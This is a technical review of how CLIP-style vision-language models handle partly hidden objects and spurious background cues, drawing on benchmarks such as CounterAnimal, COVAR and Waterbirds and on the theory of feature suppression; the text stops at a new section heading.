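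In a 2025 test of 22 chat models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score. The human results come from three volunteers who each answered 500 questions.

| Question | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
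| Questions that depend on the complete object, such as how many tyres a truck has | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| What share of the object is hidden, to within 5 points? | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Average | 35% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

The questions name the object, so none of these scores measures whether a model can recognise it. The first two rows show how well models notice that an object is partly hidden, and seven of the 22 models scored below 50% on the second. Their typical mistake was to treat a partly hidden object as complete. Most of the open-weight models noticed the occlusion in fewer than half of the partly hidden objects.

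The other rows require inferring what is out of sight, and the gap between models and people is wider there. Averaged over the 22 models, accuracy at choosing the right description fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least two fifths were. Liu and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning before answering, and reasoning raised each model's overall score by about 5 points.

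These models are now more than a year old, but Zhan, Li and colleagues (*EGM*, January 2026) still judged that even the most advanced proprietary models had not mastered drawing a box around the whole of a partly hidden object. Other researchers use counting to test whether models can infer what is hidden. In CAPTURe, a benchmark covered in the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), models must count all the objects in a regular pattern that continues behind an obstruction.

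The most recent scores come from MissingBench-Verified. On 3 and 4 October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested nine models released that year. They edited one essential part out of each object and asked whether that part was visible. The second column shows the scores after they told the model that an object detector had not found the part and asked it to reconsider its first answer.

| Model | Said the removed part was not visible | After the detector report |
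| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| People (no report) | 97.6% | – |

The human figure is close to an upper limit, because the same three people's answers decided which images needed editing again. Even so, all nine models missed the same 73 of the 452 removed parts. Models mostly called the absent part "clearly visible" rather than hard to see. Naming the part in the question might have suggested that it was there, so the researchers also asked five of the models to list every part they could see. A model that relied only on which parts an object usually has would list a removed part as often as a present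 one. The five models listed present parts 86 to 90% of the time and still listed removed parts 20 to 49% of the time, so their answers did depend partly on the picture.

The missing parts in MissingBench-Verified are not hidden behind anything, so the benchmark does not strictly test occlusion. It is sensible to assume that a bicycle has a handlebar when a hedge hides that part, but wrong when someone has removed it. A tendency to fill in the usual parts could therefore help a model name a partly hidden object but make it worse at detecting what is not visible. For the same reason, high accuracy at naming objects is weak evidence that a model has detected which parts are in view.

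It isn't clear whether these errors start in the image encoder. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of the language component of one open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Given one edited and one original image, the classifier ranked them correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the model's own answers without reasoning. The information may reach the language component but not be fully used in the answer. But the classifier may have detected traces left by the editing software, since it did about as well when it used image regions far from the missing part.

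## How does pre-training make a model depend on a part or a background?

To match a photograph of a dog with its caption, a model may need to learn only the head or a familiar background, rather than everything that makes a dog recognisable. Proofs about simplified models and experiments with planted cues both support this. Chen and colleagues also attribute the reliance on one part to how rare a class was in the pre-training data, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

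### Why learning slows once one cue is enough

When CLIP trains on a photograph of a cow in a pasture, in a batch of 1,000 image-text pairs, its loss for that image is −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the right caption. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, derived the gradients of this kind of loss. Training pulls an image and its match together with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so the pull fades as p approaches 1.

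The table below uses invented cosines and a scale factor s of 100. Nine of the other captions describe other animals in pastures. Each cue the model learns puts the right caption 0.05 ahead of every caption that doesn't fit the cue.

| Cues learned so far | Probability of the right caption (p) | Strength of the pull (1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| Pasture | 6.0% | 0.94 |
| Pasture and the cow's head | 90.4% | 0.10 |

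If the model has learned only the pasture, the pull stays strong because other captions describe sheep and horses in fields. Once the model has also learned the head, only a tenth of the pull remains for learning the flank, legs and tail. Other captions about cows would change this little, because a caption such as "a cow in a field" fits any cow in a field, and knowing about tails doesn't help to tell two of them apart. The pull becomes strong again when the learned cue fails, for example when a tree hides the cow's head. How much the model learns about the rest of the cow therefore depends on how many such pictures it is trained on.

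Researchers call the result feature suppression. The model uses some of the features that would predict the right match and ignores the others. Robinson and colleagues proved that training for longer would not necessarily fix this. They assumed that an image consists of independent features, that each feature varies enough to fill the whole embedding space by itself, and that the number of mismatches is unlimited. Under these conditions, an encoder can ignore any one feature completely and still reach the lowest possible loss. The proof shows only that this can happen, and a dog's head surely carries less information than they assumed for each feature.

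They also trained 33 small networks on artificial pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. The networks with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the matching harder by giving more weight to the most similar mismatches improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) suggests that training may not escape such solutions because their loss can be very close to the minimum.

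These networks learned from images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. Developers using this method can block a known shortcut by varying it at random. For example, according to *Feature Dropout* (2022), SimCLR needed random colour changes because the network could otherwise match copies by colour alone. CLIP instead matches images with captions, so the features it learns depend on what the captions mention.

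### What captions leave out

*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph with two captions, "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". An encoder can match the photograph with either caption by representing only the boats and the car. It may then drop the car's colour and the street, and training puts even less pressure on it to keep details that neither caption mentions.

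A caption such as "our dog at the beach" leaves out even more. It fits equally well whether the model has learned the dog's head, its body or both. The model can tell dogs from sand only by comparing many captions that mention only one of them.

Bleeker and colleagues tested how strongly a shared cue can keep a model from learning other information. They added matching, meaningless identifiers to images and their captions, then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model from scratch on the altered pairs. Both models learned mainly the identifiers. Two methods meant to reduce the problem only partly restored performance. One, by Robinson and colleagues, weakens whichever features currently separate the pairs. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) also reports severe feature suppression in CLIP without planted cues, based on how poorly CLIP captures a range of attributes.

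An earlier experiment was more favorable to CLIP's method. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) stamped symbols that correlated with the labels onto training images, then manipulated the symbols to mislead the models. A convolutional network trained on labels failed completely. A model trained on image-text pairs did better, though it still failed almost half the time after fine-tuning.

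The captions probably explain the difference. Bleeker and colleagues put the identifiers in the captions as well as the images, so learning them directly improved the matching. The symbols appeared only in the images, so they were less useful to a model trained on text. Real backgrounds fall between these two cases, since some captions mention the pasture and others don't.

### When does CLIP's objective protect against backgrounds?

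Two theoretical analyses disagree about whether contrastive training makes a model more robust. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that it does when the captions are detailed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that the CLIP objective does not itself add robustness. The two analyses use nearly the same mathematical model, and their disagreement comes mostly from one assumption.

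In that model, two numbers describe each image. The animal's number averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of σ because individual animals vary. The background's number averages +μ for grass and −μ for sand, and varies much less. Nearly all training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, while in the test images animal and background are independent. The encoders are linear, the captions mention everything in the image, and a simplified loss replaces the softmax with differences between similarities.

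After training, the model chooses "cow" when the following score is positive:

score = (1 + σ²) · animal + μ(2r − 1) · background

Here r is the share of training images in which the background fits the class. The first weight grows with σ because the loss also contrasts each cow with the captions of other cows, and only the cow's individual features can distinguish it from the others. A classifier trained on labels never has to tell cows apart. Under Xue and colleagues' assumptions, such a classifier relies mostly on the less variable background and gets at most 67% of test images right.

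Xue and colleagues set μ to 1, making the background signal as strong as the animal's. With σ = 1, they prove that contrastive training reaches at least 81% accuracy, when no model could exceed 85%. Wang and colleagues assume a stronger background signal, with μ at least (σ² + 2)/2, or 1.5 when σ = 1. They prove that CLIP then misclassifies about half or more of the images in which animal and background conflict. The next table applies the score above to three background strengths, with σ = 1, r close to 1 and a background that hardly varies.

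| Background strength μ | Accuracy, background fits | Accuracy, background conflicts | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Xue and colleagues) | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| 1.5 (Wang and colleagues' minimum) | 98% | 45% | 72% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% |

So the two theorems are compatible, and which one applies depends on how prominent the background is. Its prominence must differ between classes, and even between photographs of one class.

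Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that CLIP can fail, but it does not compare CLIP with a classifier trained on labels. Their claim that the objective adds no robustness therefore rests on experiments. In one, they placed objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of the training images in each class sharing a background colour. They fine-tuned CLIP with its contrastive loss on captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. When the colours changed, CLIP did not do meaningfully better with either kind of caption than with ordinary fine-tuning on labels. Using a perfect text encoder gave a similar result.

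Xue and colleagues' theory would predict little benefit from such captions. It implies that captions make a model more robust when they describe how the animals themselves vary, for instance by describing a cow as brown and lying down. Under the theory, describing variation in the background makes almost no difference, and captions that only repeat the label don't help. In their experiments on real captions, replacing the captions with labels made the models less robust, but the overall benefit was modest. Contrastive training was more robust than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict, but that accuracy was lower, so the two methods scored about the same on the shifted test sets.

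They describe a second way captions can help. If every training picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier trained on labels treats green as part of being a tree. A picture of a wolf can break that link if its caption also mentions a bare tree. In their example, the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the real one, and features that appear incidentally in other classes have a third of their usual strength. A classifier trained on labels gets at most 60% right. Contrastive training gets everything right, but their formula guarantees this only if there are more than 3,500 classes and the captions mention the incidental features often enough. Web data might provide that variety, but a small dataset would not.

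Neither theory explains why a model would learn a dog's head and neglect its body. If a second real part replaces the background in this model, both parts receive a positive weight, because both occur with the class and the class description refers to both. The simplified loss also has no softmax, so the pressure to learn the second part never weakens. To explain reliance on one part, we therefore need the research on feature suppression, much of which used networks trained without captions.

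### Estimating class frequencies in data that nobody can inspect

Feature suppression could be worse for rare classes because their photographs are less varied. If one dog photograph in ten hides the head, a collection of 20,000 includes about 2,000 in which a model can't use the head to recognize the dog, while a collection of 50 includes about five. A rare class will probably also appear in fewer poses and settings.

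Unbalanced pre-training data leaves a model's weights biased towards some classes. Chen and colleagues call this bias parameter imbalance and measure it by dividing the pre-training frequency of the most common class by that of the least common. They had no access to CLIP's training data, so they estimated the frequencies with a method from *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023).

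The method works backwards from the model's predictions. If common classes have an advantage, mistakes should run mostly from rare classes towards common ones. Suppose CLIP gives cow photographs an average of 90% for "cow" and 10% for "yak", and yak photographs 30% for "cow" and 70% for "yak". The estimated frequencies must then satisfy

q(cow) = 0.9 · q(cow) + 0.3 · q(yak)

so q(cow) is three times q(yak). Chen and colleagues use another version, which searches for the frequencies that give the lowest loss on labelled images once their logarithms have been subtracted from the scores. Zhu and colleagues checked both versions on small networks trained on two classes in known proportions, from 10:90 to 90:10, and the estimates came close to the true values.

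For the scene classes of Places365-LT, Chen and colleagues estimate a ratio of 57.5 for CLIP, 60.2 for MetaCLIP and 63.3 for OpenCLIP. For comparison, the largest class in the Places365-LT training set has 996 times as many images as the smallest. The three estimates are surprisingly close, given that OpenAI and MetaCLIP limited the number of pairs per query and LAION did not.

The estimates may reflect more than class frequency. Zhu and colleagues caution that the estimates describe the bias on one kind of image, not the whole pre-training set. If a dataset has as many cats as dogs but more sketches of dogs, a test on sketches will make dogs look more common. A class may also look rare if CLIP assigns it a low probability because it recognises the class poorly or because the name is ambiguous, as "crane" is. This could explain why accuracy varies strongly with the estimated frequencies,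 even though *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* found only a weak link between accuracy and actual class frequency.

### Why correcting the scores leaves the weights unchanged

Logit adjustment is the usual remedy for unequal class sizes in the task data. It subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from that class's score, which is the same correction used for label shift. Developers can do this after training or build the frequencies into the training loss. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, corrected its scores afterwards, and grouped the same test results in two ways, first by class frequency in the task data and then by estimated class frequency in pre-training.

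| Dataset and grouping | Most frequent classes | Middle group | Least frequent classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-LT, by task data | 79.7% | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-LT, by estimated pre-training frequency | 88.1% | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| Places365-LT, by task data | 50.4% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Places365-LT, by estimated pre-training frequency | 67.7% | 49.6% | 37.2% |

On Places365-LT, the correction leaves no disadvantage for classes that are rare in the task data, but a 30-point gap remains between the classes that pre-training seems to have favoured and those it disfavoured.

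Logit adjustment changes a class's score by the same amount for every image. This works well when the bias is a general preference for some classes, as it largely is when light fine-tuning trains a new classifier on unbalanced data. But it can't separate images that have almost the same embedding. If the encoder produces such embeddings for a yak and a cow whose heads are hidden, raising the "yak" score enough to correct the yak's label will also cause the model to label the cow a yak.

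Chen and colleagues also built the correction into the fine-tuning loss and included the estimated pre-training frequencies. Accuracy on the neglected ImageNet-LT classes was still 65.3%. To check the embeddings, they labelled each test image according to the most similar labelled images. Accuracy was then 71.3% with both sets of frequencies in the loss, 71.4% with only the task frequencies and 71.3% with no correction. The embeddings could not change much, though, because this kind of fine-tuning freezes nearly all of the encoder's weights.

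More thorough fine-tuning reduces the bias. Zhu and colleagues sorted ImageNet's classes by estimated pre-training frequency and compared the top third with the bottom third. Zero-shot CLIP scored 78.0% on the top third and 57.2% on the bottom third. Fine-tuning all the weights on the full ImageNet training set raised these scores to 83.6% and 77.3% and cut the gap from 20.8 points to 6.3. Combining the fine-tuned model with a corrected zero-shot model raised the bottom third to 78.8%, which suggests that part of the bias is a simple tendency to predict frequent classes, which a correction can remove.

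It also seems to matter little whether the same classes are rare in the pre-training and task data. Chen and colleagues built versions of Places365 in which the task data favoured either the same classes as the pre-training data or the opposite ones. Average accuracy was 50.8% with the same classes favoured and 51.2% with the opposite ones, compared with 53.6% when the task data were balanced.

### Are the neglected classes simply harder?

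Grouping classes by estimated frequency is partly circular. The method labels a class as rare when CLIP assigns it too little probability, and a model that seldom predicts a class will usually score badly on it. Fine-tuned versions of the same model may keep that weakness, whatever its cause.

To test whether these classes are hard for any network, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-LT from random starting weights. They then sorted its accuracy by the frequencies estimated for CLIP and found no downward trend. If the neglected classes were harder to tell apart in general, this network should have done worse on them too, so the weakness appears to come from CLIP's pre-training rather than the photographs.

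The control is limited because Chen and colleagues plot the curve but give no figures for it, and because the variation in ImageNet-LT images per class, from 5 to 1,280, could hide a moderate trend. The network also differs from CLIP in design and never uses class names, so the control can't rule out ambiguous names as a cause. Zhu and colleagues found that frequencies estimated with one OpenAI model also improved two others trained on the same data, raising zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 69.4% and from 75.6% to 76.4%. The bias is therefore not specific to one network, but ambiguous names would also affect all three models.

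Even if rarity explains the lower accuracy, it may not make a model rely on a single part. The model could do badly on a rare class because it has learned every part of the animal poorly. The training signal to learn other parts also fades for common classes, since the head can be enough to identify a dog no matter how many dogs the model has seen. None of these experiments varies how common a class is in pre-training and then measures how much the model relies on one part. Chen and colleagues infer the link between rarity and reliance from their heatmaps and four occluded images.

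### Experiments that vary the pre-training data

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of variety more directly, although they varied image style rather than the visible parts of objects. They trained CLIP models on natural photographs plus different mixtures of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches, keeping the training sets similar in size. They then tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

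| Added to the natural photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of some other classes in the test's list of answers | 19.2% |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of some other classes in the list | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of classes not in the list | 36.9% |
| The four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

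Varied styles helped considerably even without any sketches, but sketches of other classes among the possible answers didn't help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns to associate sketches with the classes it has seen sketched, which makes the style a spurious cue. Accuracy rose by about 9 points when they used sketches of classes that were not possible answers, but those sketches came from a different collection, so some of the gain may have another cause.

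Something similar could happen with hidden parts, though this is an extrapolation from image styles. If pre-training included many cows with hidden heads but no yaks with hidden heads, a model might treat a hidden head as evidence against "yak". The balance of poses and views across classes would then matter, as well as the variety within each class.

Training on a variety of styles did not always help. When the training data included all the other styles but quick drawings of only some classes, models recognised 50.7% of quick drawings from those classes but only 1.7% from the remaining classes. Removing style names from the captions did not help. Quick drawings shared fewer internal features with the other styles, so what the models had learned about a class from those styles apparently did not carry over to quick drawings.

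Classifiers trained on labels also became more robust as the range of styles grew, though CLIP stayed ahead of them. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain CLIP's lead, which would fit Xue and colleagues' theory. Earlier studies reviewed by Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness depended more on the make-up of its training data than on the amount of data, the use of language or the contrastive loss. The amount of data also seems to matter little for backgrounds, since larger pre-training sets did not reliably reduce CLIP's errors on Wang and colleagues' images of animals in unusual settings.

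## How many failures come from spurious cues?

A model can learn to use a background as a cue without making many mistakes because of it. In experiments, replacing or removing backgrounds changes some of CLIP's answers, but it is harder to tell how many of its errors come from backgrounds. On CounterAnimal, a widely used test of CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, estimates of how much of the accuracy gap is due to the background range from about a tenth to just over two fifths.

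### Animals on easy and hard backgrounds

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each of a set of ImageNet's animal classes.
2. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damaged images, and animals that were largely hidden or took up little of the picture.
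3. They labelled the remaining backgrounds by hand, with labels such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pairs and kept the classes whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the class's easy group, and the one with the lowest became its hard group.

This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Wang and colleagues then tested many other models, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

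| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | WIT (OpenAI) | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | WIT (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
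| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion strictly filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP models pick up spurious cues from web data, and that these cues have much less effect on models trained on ImageNet. They also found that larger models and better-filtered data reduced the drop. Spurious cues are still a common explanation for the drop. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, takes it as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

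The 30-point drop in the top row overstates the effect, because Wang and colleagues used the model in that row to find the best and worst background for each class. The selection therefore partly reflects chance results on individual photographs. It also favours the ImageNet models, because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that cause trouble for CLIP, and a selection based on an ImageNet model might have produced different ones. Even so, the ImageNet models have only a small advantage over CLIP trained on well-filtered data. The DataComp model and ConvNeXt-L both score about 89% on the easy group, and their drops differ by less than two points.

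The benefit of larger models depends on how one measures it. With the same 2 billion LAION pairs, accuracy falls by 20.0 points from the easy group to the hard one for ViT-B/16 and by 10.6 points for ViT-bigG/14. But the larger model makes fewer errors on both groups, and its error rate rises by a factor of 1.85, from 12.4% to 23.0%. The smaller model's rises by a factor of 1.75, from 26.8% to 46.8%. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for each model's accuracy on the easy group, but the ratio of errors doesn't improve with size here.

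### The animals differ too

The easy and hard groups contain photographs of different individual animals, and the background is often related to what an animal is doing or how much of it is visible. Flamingos are easy on water and hard against the sky, where they are probably flying. Sea lions are easy on sand and hard in water, which is a normal place for them but probably hides much of the body. Ptarmigans and Arctic foxes are easy on snow and hard on grass, but both are white in winter and brown in summer, so their color often changes along with the background.

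Agarwal and colleagues used their masking method, cluster-based concept importance, to separate errors due to the background from other errors. The method sorts the image's patches into groups with similar embeddings, seven in their illustrations, and blocks one group at a time. If the similarity between the image and a class description is s with all patches and sₖ without group k, the weight of that group in the heatmap is

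wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

For each of CLIP's mistakes on CounterAnimal, they made a heatmap for the class it had wrongly chosen. A segmentation program outlined the foreground objects, and they called the error background-driven if the heatmap lay mostly outside those outlines. For the other errors, they asked the chat model GPT-4o whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the background explains little of this gap. They attribute 6.23% of failures in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set to the background, while most errors were confusions between similar classes, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah. These percentages appear to be shares of the errors rather than of all photographs, because the share for similar classes, 60.4%, is higher than either error rate.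 If so, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones. This 1.4-point rise is about a tenth of the 14.5-point rise in the overall error rate.

This is probably an underestimate. The heatmap shows which region supports the wrong answer, but a model can also fail because the background that usually supports the right answer is missing. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers and assumes that the animal and the background contribute separately to each class's similarity score.

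| Class | From the animal | From snow | From grass | Total on snow | Total on grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polar bear | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Brown bear | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The model gives the right answer on snow and says "brown bear" on grass. Nearly all of the wrong answer's score on grass comes from the animal, so the method would classify this as a confusion between similar animals, even though the change of background caused the error. The error count also leaves out correct answers that depend on the background. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' own examples, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel from the surrounding water.

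The assumption of separate contributions is fairly realistic for CLIP. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) made 300,000 pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared each picture's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. With a ViT-B/16, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, compared with 0.72 for a network trained on ImageNet labels. These figures somewhat overstate the match, because the embeddings of natural images all point in broadly similar directions.

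### Taking the background away

A more direct test is to remove the background and see whether the gap disappears. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, using a segmentation model that outlines every object in a photograph. They kept one object, painted everything else grey, cropped the picture around the object and enlarged the crop to full size. If the background caused the whole gap, the easy and hard groups should then be about equally difficult.

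For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the object's outline along with the whole picture. Its gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. They conclude that the background is a factor but might not be the main reason the hard photographs are hard.

| Test on CounterAnimal | Model | Gap | Part attributed to the background |
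| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmaps of errors (Agarwal and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 14.5 points | 1.4 points (10%) |
| Outline as additional input (Rubinstein and colleagues) | AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.0 points | 1.8 points (11%) |
| Grey background and cropping (Rubinstein and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.0 points | 6.5 points (43%) |

The grey-background test deserves the most weight because it is the only one that removes the background. Its estimate could be too high or too low. Cropping makes small animals larger, so some of the 6.5 points may come from the change in size. But outlines are probably less accurate for an animal among branches than for one on open ground, and those errors would keep the hard group difficult. When Rubinstein and colleagues used outlines from a less accurate segmentation method, the gap shrank only to 12.7 points.

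They also had to decide which outlined object was the animal. In the main test, they used the true label and chose the object to which CLIP gave the highest probability for the right class. This raises accuracy and can't be done in normal use, when the label is unknown, but it hardly affects the gap. When they chose the object without the label, by how certain several CLIP models were about it, the gap was 8.8 points.

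### Putting the same object somewhere else

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to test what happens when the background is misleading, which removing the background cannot show. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image generator, to place each object in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. On the resulting 33,000 images, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points lower on average than on the originals. Accuracy dropped little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

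These results are hard to reconcile with their analysis of errors. They classify 15.6% of the errors on the new images as background-driven, compared with 9.1% on ImageNet as a whole. CLIP mislabelled 47.8% of the new images and, judging from the average drop in accuracy, about 24% of the originals. If the ImageNet share also holds for these 33 classes, background-driven errors rose by about 5 percentage points. That is roughly a fifth of the drop, even though only the background was supposed to change. Either the heatmaps miss most of the background's effect, as in the polar bear example, or something else made the images harder.

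The editing itself may be one cause. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to leave the subject intact, but it may still have changed some details. Image editors can alter more than the area they are meant to change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that one detector of edited images was about as accurate on the supposedly unedited area alone (94.9%) as on the whole image (94.2%). This doesn't show that editing lowered CLIP's accuracy, because the traces a detector finds may not affect CLIP.

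A suitable control would put each image through the same editing without giving it an unusual background. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) uses such controls because a forgery detector might otherwise react to the processing rather than the new background. For COVAR, Emu2 could redraw each photograph with its original kind of background. Agarwal and colleagues describe no such control, so it is unclear how many of the 23.8 points come from the editing. The small drops for chimpanzees and warplanes suggest that editing doesn't harm recognition in general, but recognising a particular lizard probably depends on finer detail.

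The new settings also introduce cues for other classes. CLIP tended to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" for objects on railway tracks, and it called a barn spider on a beach a crab. These errors are better evidence of reliance on backgrounds than the average drop, because damage from editing would not by itself make CLIP label unrelated objects as trains. Some of the errors may be reasonable, though. ImageNet has a class for seashores, so a picture of an object on a beach can have two correct labels.

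Agarwal and colleagues also used image generators to change the object's size and the viewpoint. Shrinking the object within a larger scene lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background-driven share of errors to 33.9%. New viewpoints lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but left that share at 16.8%. Differences in size and pose can therefore produce gaps as large as those from a change of background. Shrinking the object also makes the background more influential, so the effects of size and background are not fully separate.

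### Birds on land and water

Waterbirds, an older dataset, comes closer to a proper control. The task is to say whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water, so birds in matching and mismatched settings have gone through the same editing.

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested a CLIP model they had trained. It recognised 80.2% of waterbirds on water but 48.1% on land, and 71.7% of landbirds on land but 38.8% on water, a drop of 32 to 33 points for each kind of bird. OpenAI's CLIP showed similar trends. In a modified model, which builds the image's embedding from the strongest response at any position in the picture, the drops were only 2.0 and 4.1 points.

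Newer models still have this problem. Zaazou and Thomas report that, on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, zero-shot accuracy was 51.3% for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, about the same as guessing between two classes. Average accuracies were 74.5% and 72.4%. Larger models seem to do better. Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6% on the worst combination for CLIP ViT-L/14, although differences in the class descriptions may also contribute. Painting the background grey raised that figure to 96.0% when they used the true label to select the bird, and to 86.8% when they did not.

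Fine-tuning on biased data makes models rely much more on spurious cues. When Zaazou and Thomas trained a linear probe on images in which every bird matched its background, so that either cue was enough to classify the image, CLIP's accuracy in the worst group fell to 24.5%.

Backgrounds can change a large share of CLIP's answers, but Waterbirds is a poor guide to how often they do so in ordinary use. Its classes are defined by habitat. Unlike "black swan", the word "waterbird" names a setting, so a description that contains it may match a picture of a lake whatever bird is in it. Half of the test images also have a mismatched background, which must be far more than in most collections of photographs.

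### Failures that come from words

Tests that vary only the background can't find other misleading cues. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for such cues inside CLIP without choosing candidates in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's final image representation as a sum of at most 64 components from a set of 30,000. Many of the components respond to something recognisable, such as clip art or a colour.

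They next estimated how much each component contributed to the similarity y between an image and a class description. They multiplied the component's strength a by ∂y/∂a, which approximates how far y would fall if the component were absent. They measured each component's usual contribution in real images of a class, then looked for images from outside the class that still scored highly. In those images, they flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual value.

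After inspecting the flagged components by hand, Dreyer and colleagues found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds.

- An ambiguous word matches the wrong thing, as when "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.
- A compound name such as "Egyptian cat" leads to a match with the wrong images.
- Writing in the image affects the match.
- A spurious visual cue, such as an object that often accompanies the class, raises the score.

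Three of these kinds involve words, and changing the background would not fix any of those three. But the 220 cases are not a sample of CLIP's errors, so they don't show how common each kind is. The search also covers only images that wrongly received a high score for a class, so it would miss a polar bear that CLIP fails to recognise because there is no snow.

Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP coped better with spurious visual cues than linear classifiers trained on its embeddings, but worse with ambiguous words and with writing in images. They also trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, using the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. A component for reddish backgrounds contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma". Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. If the red had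 only degraded the images, both accuracies would probably have fallen, so this is good evidence that the classifier used the colour as a cue.

### What an accuracy gap can show

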